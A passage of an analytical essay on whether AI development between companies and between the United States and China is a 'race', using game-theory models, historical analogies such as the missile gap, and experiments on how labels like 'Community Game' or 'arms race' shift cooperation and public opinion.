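The leading AI companies have similar goals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes a marked increase in projects that openly aim for superintelligence. Meta and Alibaba now have such projects, as does Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that names superintelligence as its only product.

The companies have no agreed finish line. Amadori and colleagues quote Sam Altman saying that OpenAI knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and was starting to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. A company can announce a new goal before anyone agrees that it has reached the old one.

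There is also little sign that any one developer will take a lasting lead. In 2023, Anthropic told potential investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. Those years are nearly over, and different companies have kept taking the lead. The prediction could still come true, since it is about later models, but only if leads start lasting much longer.

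*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that a lead in AI is hard to keep because rivals can learn from the leader's work. Developers publish some of their methods. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and OpenAI then used it to overtake Google. Rivals can also train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Releasing a model also gives rivals information, even if the company keeps its methods secret. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 showed that a model could do much better by reasoning at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but its rivals now knew that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning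 model four months later.

Arbel and Tokson conclude that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. Their conclusion is more convincing for ideas than for machinery. They acknowledge that some leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking equipment have lasted for decades, because those industries depend on enormous investment and skills that are hard to copy. Frontier AI also needs enormous investment, which may be why the leading group stays small even though the order within it keeps changing.

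Customers also care about price and reliability, but speed still matters a lot to these companies. "Race" describes their competition reasonably well, as long as it doesn't imply that the competition will end or that one company will win. The perpetual race that Askell and colleagues describe is a closer match.

### What Washington wants to win

American officials have had at least two finish lines in mind, one of them AGI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, many officials under President Biden believed that the first country to build AGI would gain irreversible dominance. The congressional commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AI in 2024 also treated AGI as the goal.

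The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, "Winning the Race", says instead that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, says the plan treats AI as a contest with a single finish line, but people who call AI development a race have not agreed where that line is. Trump has since signed an accord on "Super Intelligence", so his administration may be moving back towards the earlier idea.

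The two goals call for opposite policies on chips. If the first country to build AGI will dominate the rest, the United States should keep its best chips away from China. If the winner is the country whose technology is used everywhere, selling chips to China could help. The Biden administration imposed broad export controls in October 2022, and the Trump administration has repeatedly loosened them, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the American government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. The change in policy could also mean that the government switched from the first goal to the second.

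### China's stated aims

China's government has said it wants to lead in AI. In 2017 it set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 (Wang, 2026, *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*). In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called on the country to "secure a competitive edge in AI", though he did not name the United States (Wong, 2025, *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative centred on the US and China*).

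The Chinese government's newer documents are mostly about using AI. The AI+ initiative, its most comprehensive national strategy, sets out how to spread AI through industries, mainly to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. According to Transformer, it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, whose benefits did not go only to the country that had them first. The Chinese term for AGI is closer in meaning to "general-purpose AI", so a Chinese promise to pursue it may be less dramatic than it sounds in English.

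Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AGI Race* reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has put China one or two years behind the United States but said the real gap is between creativity and imitation.

But Chinese companies spend much less than American ones. According to Transformer, Zhipu has raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The comparison is a little unfair because Alibaba plans to invest far more, but American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever-larger language models will produce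 AGI, which he thinks needs a body that can act in the physical world.

It is hard to tell whether China doesn't want to race or can't. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese developers to put all their resources into computing power, because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. If she is right, China's restraint may partly result from American export controls, and it could end once China makes enough good chips of its own. Huawei already has a large computing system, CloudMatrix 384, whose chips UTS (2025), an Australian university, considers comparable to top American ones.

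### How much of the race with China is fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, is the best-known critic of the race story. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), he writes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is narrower than his title suggests. He considers it a fiction that China is racing the United States to AGI, but he does not deny that the two countries compete over AI. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he even accepts that AI might one day let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an essay with Kristy Loke for The Wire China, he argues that American companies are racing one another to AGI.

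Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project and report that most of China's influential policy advisers don't think AGI is imminent. Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state project would need. Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. Chinese developers also let anyone download many of their leading models, which would be odd if they expected the technology to bring world domination. However, releasing models freely also makes sense for a company that is behind and wants to win users.

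These sources are not independent. The Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues also rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh. But the China specialists Transformer interviewed, including Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, also describe the government's aims as practical.

Those who think the race is real mostly point to how the United States and China behave. Wang calls it a modern-day space race because both governments see leadership in AI as central to economic and military power. She also says that once China's government decides a technology is strategic, it can push companies, banks and research institutions in the same direction. DeepSeek's ambitions are not national policy, but they could quickly become it. The Rhodium Group adds that American chip controls and China's responses are reinforcing each other.

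Others stress how close the competitors are. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said China was "nanoseconds" behind, The Conversation asked two experts whether China was likely to win, and Slabaugh, a professor of computer vision, said yes. Huang has an interest in selling chips to China, and he later softened his remark.

This is good evidence of rivalry and race dynamics, but it doesn't show that both countries are pursuing the same goal. The short gap between them is also evidence that being first doesn't bring a lasting advantage.

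Some defenders of the word "race" reply that AGI would be different. One Lowy Institute article argues that the first country to build it would have an almost endless monopoly, so both governments would rather launch an unsafe system than come second. Another objects that Chinese developers are close enough to follow soon afterwards, just as the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. That objection would not hold if the first country's advantage were decisive immediately. The strongest case for calling AI development a race therefore depends on the most conjectural reward for coming first.

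Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is strong as a description of China's published policy up to mid-2026, but weaker as a forecast. China's leaders could have a secret project, although the chips and electricity it would need would be hard to hide. They could also change their minds, perhaps because of American talk of a race.

### Why "arms race" fits worse

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, criticised the term "arms race" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Scholars usually reserve it for rivals whose military spending grows unusually fast, and he argued that armed forces were spending too little on AI for the term to apply. He also thought AI was more like electricity than a weapon, because armies can use it for many things. He still worried that fear of falling behind would lead armed forces to use systems they had not properly tested.

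The Pentagon's budget request for AI has since grown quickly, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. The 2024 request was still only about 0.2 percent of the whole defence budget.

Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could permanently win an arms race only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it into submission. People who talk about winning rarely say they mean any of these.

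Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, has said that military AI will be a race and that "speed wins". But being quick in battle is different from being first to invent something. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) reports that AI helped American planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026. Their advantage came from using existing AI across a large organisation.

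### Inventing AI and spreading it

A country wins a race to invent AI by getting a system working first, but it can win a competition to spread AI with a system it built a year late, if that system is cheaper or better suited to factories and hospitals. UTS reports that the United States dominates the most-cited AI papers, while China publishes more papers overall, files over 70 percent of AI patents, and is building its models into ports and power grids abroad. Patent filings are a poor measure of how much people use AI, but the ports and power grids are relevant evidence of its spread.

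Späth thinks AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, while other countries can get AI that is good enough without building frontier models. But he also finds that open models keep catching up with the leaders within months. If that continues, coming first won't settle the contest between the superpowers unless the leader can do something irreversible in those months.

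Cutting safety corners helps a developer much less in a competition to spread AI than in a race to build it first. If a country's hospitals and power companies will take ten years to adopt AI, six weeks of extra tests are unlikely to decide whose system they use. A developer might still drop a safeguard that annoys customers.

The second Lowy article suggests saying that countries need to "win the AI future". That phrase removes the finish line but still implies a winner. The following descriptions are more exact.

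| Contest | More exact description | What would make it more like a literal race |
|---|---|---|
| Model launches by leading companies | A perpetual race to stay near the front | One company building a lead that the others can't close |
| Automating AI research | A technology race for a prize that may not exist | Evidence that a small lead keeps growing |
| American and Chinese frontier models | A rivalry in which Chinese developers follow closely, without a clear shared goal | China centralising its computing power and keeping its best models secret |
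| Use of AI around the world | A competition for customers and standards | Early buyers becoming unable to switch |
| Military AI | Rival armed forces adopting a general-purpose technology | Unusually fast growth in military spending on both sides |

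## The argument that race language makes the race worse

Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing the United States now, it may feel compelled to start if the race narrative takes hold. The narrative would then be accurate because people had believed it.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early, general version of this argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which separates the dangers of race talk from those of a real race. Race talk can do harm even if nobody is racing, because a sense of urgency leaves less time to discuss what AI should be for and how to govern it. It may also persuade people to start a real race, which would give developers a reason to cut corners on safety and governance and would make conflict more likely. Even a clear victory could be dangerous, because it might leave the winner with too much power. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest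 describing AI instead as a shared project for the global good, and stressing that all countries benefit if the AI in safety-critical systems is reliable.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh reason about these effects but don't measure them. They also accept that talk of a race partly reflects real changes, such as companies competing for a small number of talented researchers. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which draws on their paper, asserts that the AI race makes precautions less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality". But whether the narrative alone has this effect is the point in dispute. If a real race causes all the harm, changing the narrative wouldn't reduce it.

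### The argument step by step

For race language to make AI development less safe by changing what rivals expect of one another, four things have to be true:

1. More people describe AI development as a race.
2. This makes developers or governments less confident that their rivals will hold back.
3. Their lower confidence makes holding back less attractive.
4. After any opposing effects, the result is less safety.

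Race language has spread. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes how, over about two years, leading AI labs and their investors moved from optimistic messages about benefiting humanity to presenting AI as a zero-sum contest. According to Transformer, technology companies now promote the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings.

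It is harder to show that race language changes what anyone expects of a rival. AI companies learn a lot about their competitors from the models they release, and the lead changes so often that executives hardly need to hear the word "race" to know that their rivals aren't holding back. Governments know much less about one another's plans, so race language could have more influence on what they expect.

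How much a rival learns from a leader's race talk depends on whether leaders who are willing to hold back use it too. Suppose China's government thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the United States would hold back if China did, and then hears the American president call AI a race that his country must win. If a president willing to hold back would say this half the time, to please voters, and an unwilling one would always say it, the chance falls to 60 percent. If both would be equally likely to say it, China learns nothing from the speech and the chance stays at 75 percent. Race talk is now so routine in Washington that the second case may be closer to the truth.

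In this example, China's confidence falls because China learns something about American intentions from the speech. So even when confidence falls, the wording may not be the cause. A president with the same intentions who avoided the word "race" would only be hiding them.

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that the race narrative encourages policymakers to interpret even defensive or precautionary measures as strategic moves. For example, if American labs tightened their security to prevent theft, Chinese policymakers might conclude that the labs were hiding a breakthrough. Race language could therefore do harm without revealing anything, by undermining evidence that could have restored trust. This is plausible, but Xiao gives no example of it happening.

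### When lower confidence changes the choice

In the first section's assurance game, being careful is the better choice only if the chance that the rival will be careful too is above two-thirds. A fall in that chance from 75 to 60 percent makes racing the better choice. At 75 percent, care is worth 3 on average and racing 2.75, but at 60 percent care is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6.

Talk that lowers a developer's confidence by 15 points changes the developer's behavior only if that confidence started between about 67 and 82 percent. A developer whose confidence drops from 95 to 80 percent stays careful, and one whose confidence drops from 50 to 35 percent was already racing.

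When the change does matter, it can confirm itself. If two developers hear the same talk and both fall to 60 percent, both will race, and each will get 2 instead of 4. Each can then point to the other's behaviour as proof that it was right to be suspicious. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, likewise warns that the arms race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* makes a similar complaint about people who treat AI's move into national security as inevitable.

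None of this can happen in the prisoner's dilemma. If that game describes AI development, better language about rivals would be pleasant but useless.

Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing gives a rough idea of where language could matter. In the earlier example, it could matter when the monthly hazard is between 0.25 and 1.5 percent, because racing and pacing are both stable in that range. The claim about language therefore depends on the danger being large enough to make joint restraint worthwhile but too small to make it automatic.

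### A larger prize or a worse enemy

Race language can also affect safety by making losing look worse, even if no one's expectations about rivals change. Suppose a developer comes to assign a value of −2, instead of 0, to being careful while its rival races. Being careful is then the better choice only if the rival has more than an 80 percent chance of being careful too. A developer that still puts that chance at 75 percent would switch from being careful to racing.

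Race language can also make winning look better. If talk of lasting dominance raised the value of racing against a careful rival from 3 to 5, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. That would turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, where building trust would no longer help.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the same effect appears as higher enmity. With public information, if hostile language raised the teams' enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, a team leading by 0.3 would lower its safety from 0.6 to 0.4.

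Examples of language that could make the race worse are easy to find. Transformer quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", which implies that an accident is a smaller risk. *Yellow Techno-Peril*, a study of anti-Chinese rhetoric, argues that racial hostility runs through the story of an AI arms race. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that reasoning similar to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind.

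An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, makes a milder version of this argument. It says that American superiority in AI can bring some benefit, but that race framing turns marginal benefits into "categorical imperatives". Officials then skip comparing costs and benefits as they would for any other technology.

This effect on the prize and on enmity probably matters more than the effect on confidence. Where safety is a matter of degree, each increase in enmity can reduce it a little further, even if no one is near a threshold. But the effect doesn't depend on the word "race". An article posted by the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues that the spectre of AI as an all-powerful machine fuels competition between nations. If so, people who warn about superintelligence may be making the prize look more valuable.

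### Two mistaken beliefs about a rival

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The next year, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles by 1961 or 1962. Politicians called the expected Soviet lead the "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers, which meant the United States was ahead.

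Kennedy's government sped up its missile programmes early in 1961. It kept building after the supposed Soviet lead in missiles turned out not to exist, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The case shows that a false belief about a rival can win wide support for going faster, and that correcting the belief may not slow anyone down.

The missile gap is much weaker evidence about the effect of wording than about the effect of mistaken beliefs. The phrase "missile gap" helped to spread the belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, but the belief came from Sputnik, the intelligence estimates and the boasts of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Officials who read the same estimates would still have worried if the supposed gap had been given a duller name. The phrase also made a factual claim that photographs could disprove, whereas "AI race" is vaguer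 and so harder to correct.

The Manhattan Project began with a more reasonable fear. Scientists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and refugee physicists worried that Germany would build a bomb first. But Germany decided in 1942 not to make an all-out attempt, and in late 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German work was still at an early stage.

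The American project carried on. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left once he learned that there was no German bomb, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. He later recalled that some were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and others hoped it would save lives in the war against Japan. Fear of a rival had started the project, but by then the scientists had other reasons to continue. Similarly, showing that China never joined an AI race might not stop it.

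Public race talk can't explain the Manhattan Project, because the work was secret. Its founders inferred the danger from what German scientists knew, so people can come to believe in a race without a popular story about one. Neither case shows how officials would have acted if they had known the same facts but described them differently.

### Would another name change the incentives?

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) attributes growing US and Chinese investment in AI to the technology's potential to amplify a state's power. On this view, both countries would keep investing whatever people called the contest.

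Some critics of race language agree that the rivalry is real. Verity Harding, who leads the Cambridge project behind the essays and was DeepMind's first global head of policy, accepts that countries will inevitably compete over AI. Xiao writes that a new framing doesn't require abandoning competition, and wants the two governments to manage risks separately from their competition over capabilities. This more modest claim is better, because the same incentives can support either mutual care or mutual racing, and language might affect which one results. But if the incentives are those of a prisoner's dilemma, the objection succeeds, at least regarding confidence in rivals.

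A related objection is that people call AI development a race because it already is one. This is mostly true for companies but less clear for governments. Amadori and colleagues quote an Axios account of private conversations in which senior officials under President Biden tied "every move, every risk" to keeping China from winning. If the officials' private beliefs were stronger than their public language, the public language probably didn't create those beliefs. But the officials may have absorbed the idea of a race from advisers and experts who used the word all the time.

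In a partial reply in the Cambridge collection, the historian Lawrence Freedman shows that domestic pressures can lock states into competition as much as genuine geopolitical necessity does. So race language could follow real pressures and still mislead people about their source. Changing the words would not remove the domestic pressures, though it might make them easier to notice.

### Warnings that use the same word

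People who want to prevent a race also talk about one. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) has a section called "AI Race", which warns that nations and corporations feel they must build AI quickly to survive. Rendall and colleagues use the phrase in their title while criticising the narrative. If the word did harm whenever anyone used it, these warnings would do harm too.

But a warning also tells people that a race would end badly. Suppose it lowers a developer's confidence in its rival from 75 to 60 percent. If it also lowers the value the developer puts on mutual racing from 2 to 1, the threshold for staying careful drops to 50 percent, and the developer stays careful. A boast about winning might lower confidence by the same amount without making mutual racing look any worse. Readers of a warning may still remember that everyone is racing and forget why this is dangerous.

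Race talk could also improve safety in other ways. A government that doesn't trust its rival may insist on inspections, or make its own companies protect their models from theft. Chatham House (2023) suggests that the word "race" may be acceptable when governments are setting a strategy, but becomes a problem when they have to put ethical safeguards into practice. A government that thinks it urgently needs an advantage might then sidestep them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and companies ask the public to accept temporary risks to privacy and security so that the country can gain a lasting lead. If people give up safeguards, the net effect of race talk is probably harmful, but this is a judgement, because nobody has measured whether the harms outweigh the benefits.

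### Other words for the same competition

Avoiding the word "race" is also risky. If AI companies weaken their safety promises because of one another, a gentler description would make this harder to see. It could also lead a developer to trust a rival wrongly, which scores 0 in the assurance game, the worst result in the table. Any replacement for "race" therefore has to describe the competition accurately.

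Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has long argued that AI is not clearly an arms race, because going fast may be bad even for the side that does it. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she concedes that this is hard to explain when the people involved are going fast and say they are racing. She proposes calling it a "Trojan horse race", meaning a race for a prize that may harm whoever brings it home.

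Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* quotes Harding's warning that leaders who believe they are in a life-or-death race will follow one rule, "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up". She recommends the space race as a model, because diplomacy turned that rivalry into a system of rules. Martha Lane Fox, a British entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords, points to aviation, where companies innovate under strict common standards.

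| Alternative | Suggested by | What it might change |
|---|---|---|
| A shared project for the global good | Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh | Enmity |
| A shared challenge that includes competition | Xiao | Enmity and confidence in the rival |
| A Trojan horse race | Grace | How valuable winning looks |
| Leadership in useful, reliable and safe AI | Lawfare | What counts as being ahead |
| A space race that led to common rules | Harding, in Computer Weekly | Confidence that rivals can agree |
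| An industry like aviation | Lane Fox, in Computer Weekly | Whether safety looks like an obstacle |

The space race is a risky comparison because, as Lawfare points out, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also uses it to argue that America must win again. The phrase "shared challenge" is less likely to backfire, but a government that distrusts its rival has little reason to believe it. Xiao's proposals for joint exercises on AI failures and a way to communicate about incidents might do more than the phrase, because they would give each country some evidence of how the other behaves.

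Grace's phrase fits the payoff tables best, because it is about the value of winning and doesn't require anyone to trust a rival. It would persuade only people who already think advanced AI could be dangerous to its owner, and everyone else would probably notice only the word "race".

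## Experiments on whether the label changes what people do

An experiment on race language would give people the same choice under different names and see whether they chose differently. Psychologists and economists have run experiments of this kind since the early 1990s, first with simple games and later with news articles and surveys. Few of them are about AI, and no published one seems to compare calling AI development a race with describing the same facts neutrally.

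### The Community Game and the Wall Street Game

The best-known label experiment is *The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004). Pairs of American students played seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were the same for everyone, but the experimenters called the game the "Community Game" for some pairs and the "Wall Street Game" for others. Students cooperated roughly two thirds of the time in the Community Game and one third in the Wall Street Game. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), which reviews this research, gives the difference as 34.6 percentage points.

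A second experiment used Israeli pilots. In both experiments, people who knew the players predicted how they would behave. They greatly underestimated the label's effect, and a player's reputation did not predict whether he or she would cooperate. So an executive's claim that calling something a race doesn't affect the company's decisions is weak evidence that it doesn't. But the review lists only 48 players for the experiment with the 34.6-point difference, so the true effect could easily be half as large.

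Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social framing effects*, ran a larger test with a single round. Cooperation was 18.5 points higher when the game was called the "Community Game" than when it was called the "Stock Market Game". The label made no difference in a version where only one player controlled her own move, or in another where the players moved one after the other. If the word "Community" made people want to cooperate, it should have raised cooperation in those versions too. Ellingsen and colleagues conclude that labels change what players expect of one another, not what they want.

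Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Do People Care about Social Context?* with a dictator game, in which one person divides some money and the other has no say. The divider doesn't have to guess what the other person will do, and labels made no difference. However, *Investigating Dishonesty* reports that another team did find an effect when it described the division as a tax.

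This is decent evidence that race language could lower a developer's confidence in its rivals. It also suggests the effect would be strongest where a company has to guess, such as about how long a rival tested a model or what the rival is training in secret.

### Why expectations matter in a prisoner's dilemma

Players' expectations affected their choices in these experiments because many people dislike cheating a partner who cooperates. Without that dislike, expectations shouldn't matter in a prisoner's dilemma. In the first payoff table, racing against a careful rival was worth 4 and mutual care was worth 3. If guilt lowers the 4 to 2, the game becomes an assurance game for that player. She does better to be careful if she thinks her partner is more than 50 percent likely to be careful, so a label that lowers her estimate from 60 to 40 percent changes her choice.

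Such people are common. In the experiment that accompanies the 2023 review, between 60 and 77 percent of players under each label were conditional cooperators, who give more when they expect others to give more. A company that answers to investors may feel no such guilt. In that case, a label that changes what the company expects others to do would change its choice only if profits alone already made the situation an assurance game, in which each side does best to cooperate if the others do.

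Players in these experiments also know exactly what each outcome pays, so the experiments are a poor test of whether race language makes second place seem worse.

### Replications, and a neutral name

Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects or none. The review gives figures for four two-person prisoner's dilemmas that compared "Community" with a financial name. Cooperation was higher under "Community" by 34.6 points with 48 players, 18.5 with 448, and 10.7 with 204, but lower by 8.9 points with 52. The average increase, weighted by the number of players, is roughly 15 points. The effects are generally weaker in games with more than two players, which is relevant to a contest among five or so AI companies.

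Most of this research also lacks a neutral label for comparison. If people cooperate more in the Community Game than in the Wall Street Game, the competitive name may have reduced cooperation, or the friendly name may have increased it. The 2023 experiment at ETH Zurich therefore added a neutral title, "Game". Its 188 participants played in groups of four. Each got 20 points and decided how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. A player got back only 0.4 of each point she put in, so she did best by keeping everything, but the group did best if everyone gave everything.

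| Title of the game | Average contribution in a single round | Average contribution over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 10.5 | 8.3 |
| Community Game | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Wall Street Game | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| Environment Game | 11.9 | 9.6 |

The game's title made no significant difference in the single round. Over ten rounds, with groups changing each time, people gave more in the Community Game than in the neutral or Wall Street versions. They gave slightly less in the Wall Street version than in the neutral one, but not significantly so. If "race" works like "Wall Street", replacing it with a neutral word might do very little, and a cooperative description such as "shared project" might do more.

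The title mattered mainly for people who had already shown, in a separate task, that they cared about other people's payoffs. Over the ten rounds, their contributions fell from 76 to 67 percent of their points in the Community Game and from 49 to 28 percent in the Wall Street Game. So a label may most affect developers who are already willing to be careful. But only two sessions used each title, and people in a session respond to one another, so one unusually generous session could explain much of the difference.

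The direction of the effect isn't reliable either. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) used a repeated game in which some players moved before others, and people contributed more under the Wall Street name. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the players' expectations. This again suggests that expectations cause the effect, but we can't assume that a competitive word always makes people expect less cooperation from others.

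### "Race" compared with "war"

*Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change* (Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau, 2017) tested the race metaphor on climate change rather than AI. Participants read a short article about American efforts to reduce carbon emissions, which described either a war against climate change, a race against it, or just an issue. According to an account in The Conversation, there were 3,000 participants, and the article said the country wanted to "combat" excessive energy use in the war version and "go after" it in the race version.

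Readers of the war version saw more urgency and more risk than readers of the race version, and were more willing to change their own behaviour. Readers of the plain version tended to fall in between. These results give no sign that "race" makes people feel more urgency than neutral wording does, and the word "arms" may have more effect than "race" in the phrase "arms race".

The comparison with AI is loose, though, because a race against China has a human opponent and going faster may mean skipping tests, whereas in a race against climate change everyone is on the same side and going faster is good. In *War metaphors in public discourse* (2018), Flusberg and colleagues themselves warn that a war metaphor's effect depends on context and that blanket statements about its usefulness are misguided.

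Researchers also disagree about how much metaphors matter. In a 2011 experiment, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to favour tougher policing than people who read about it as a "virus". Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) repeated the test, adding a version with no metaphor, and found no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied that opinions about the policies on offer had changed since the first experiment, and reported an effect again with updated measures. An effect that appears or disappears with changes like these is probably small, at least after people have read one short text.

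### Arms race messages in an American survey

The closest experiment about AI is in *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), which reports a June 2018 survey of American adults. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 people and used matching to narrow them to a representative sample of 2,000. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance.

They assigned people at random to read one of three short news articles or none:

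- The first said that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior national security official.
- The second said that an arms race with China could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then said how much they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both.

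The only clear effect came from the article that quoted Musk, which lowered support for military investment. The chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* gives the decrease as 27 percent, but the report's summary says that support "slightly decreases". The questionnaire in *Appendix B* gives each answer a numerical code, so the 27 percent may be a shift of 0.27 points on the agreement scale. That would fit the summary much better than a fall of 27 percentage points in the share of people who agreed.

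The effect itself may also be due to chance. Three articles and two statements give six comparisons. If no article had an effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would pass the usual test of significance about 26 percent of the time. The Hawking article contained a similar warning about war and did not change people's views, so the Musk result needs replication.

The study has a bigger problem as evidence about the label, because all the participants read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning" before anyone saw an article. Both statements mentioned the arms race as well. Zhang and Dafoe's results therefore can't show how people would have responded if nobody had mentioned a race. The article about staying ahead of China may have had no effect because such messages don't work, or because the opening sentence had already influenced participants in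 the same way.

### Newer experiments and two kinds of pilot

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, a national survey experiment by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, found that people expressed more support for AI after reading about it as social progress than as a Pandora's box. Pictures alone, including ones of menacing AIs from films, made no difference. Because one description makes AI sound good and the other makes it sound bad, while people use "race" both to promote AI and to warn about it, we can infer little from this result about the effect of the word "race".

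*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a newer experiment on public support for AI rules. The experiment tests whether people prefer rules from governments or companies, and whether they prefer national or international rules. It doesn't compare race wording with any other wording.

A few people have run small tests closer to the subject. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a researcher asked 42 members of a chat channel for readers of the web forum LessWrong how likely various agreements between the United States and China were. About half first had to imagine being president and decide whether to attack China, which was about to hand control of its military to a rapidly improving AI. That group rated cooperation slightly more likely. For example, they put the chance that the two countries would pause AI development together at 19 percent on average,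 compared with 13 percent in the other group.

The frightening story about a rival made people more hopeful about cooperation, which is the opposite of what the language claim predicts. But 38 percent of those who read the scenario also chose to attack. The combined result only just reached statistical significance, and the participants were unusually interested in AI. Two other pilots, with 39 and 40 Americans, found no significant change in support for cooperation. One used a similar scenario, and the other led people to think about whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI. Experiments of this size are useful for trying out questions, but they would miss most effects as small as those in the larger label experiments.

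### What the polls measure

A poll can test whether wording changes people's answers only if it gives different wordings to comparable groups. Most AI polls don't do this, but they show what people say when they have to weigh safety against leading in AI.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters from April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China, though an earlier survey by the same firm found that a majority also wanted to keep the lead and slow China down. Mentioning China evidently didn't turn the majority against regulation. It may have changed some people's answers, but the survey can't show this because no comparable group answered the question without China in it.

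How much people say they care about leading in AI depends on the question. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43 percent of 3,488 adults thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in AI, and another 34 percent thought it somewhat important. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes a more enthusiastic public. Pew also found that 36 percent thought China was ahead and 12 percent thought the United States was. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents rated China's AI research slightly higher than America's in 2018, so this belief predates much of the current race talk.

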